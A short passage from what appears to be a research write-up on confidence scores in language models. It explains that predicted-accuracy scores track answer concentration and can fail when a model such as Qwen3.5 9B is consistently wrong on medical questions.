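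The agreement with concentration is informative because training did not reward it directly. The agreement also persisted when the score came from a middle layer, so the score wasn't simply copied from the output layer. Concentrated answers are more often right, so training a model to predict accuracy can lead it to rely on concentration.

That reliance fails when a model consistently chooses the same wrong option. Qwen3.5 9B did this on many medical questions, where both its scores and concentration were high. To catch such errors, the held-out measure would have to use something other than the model's distribution of answers, such as another model's answers.
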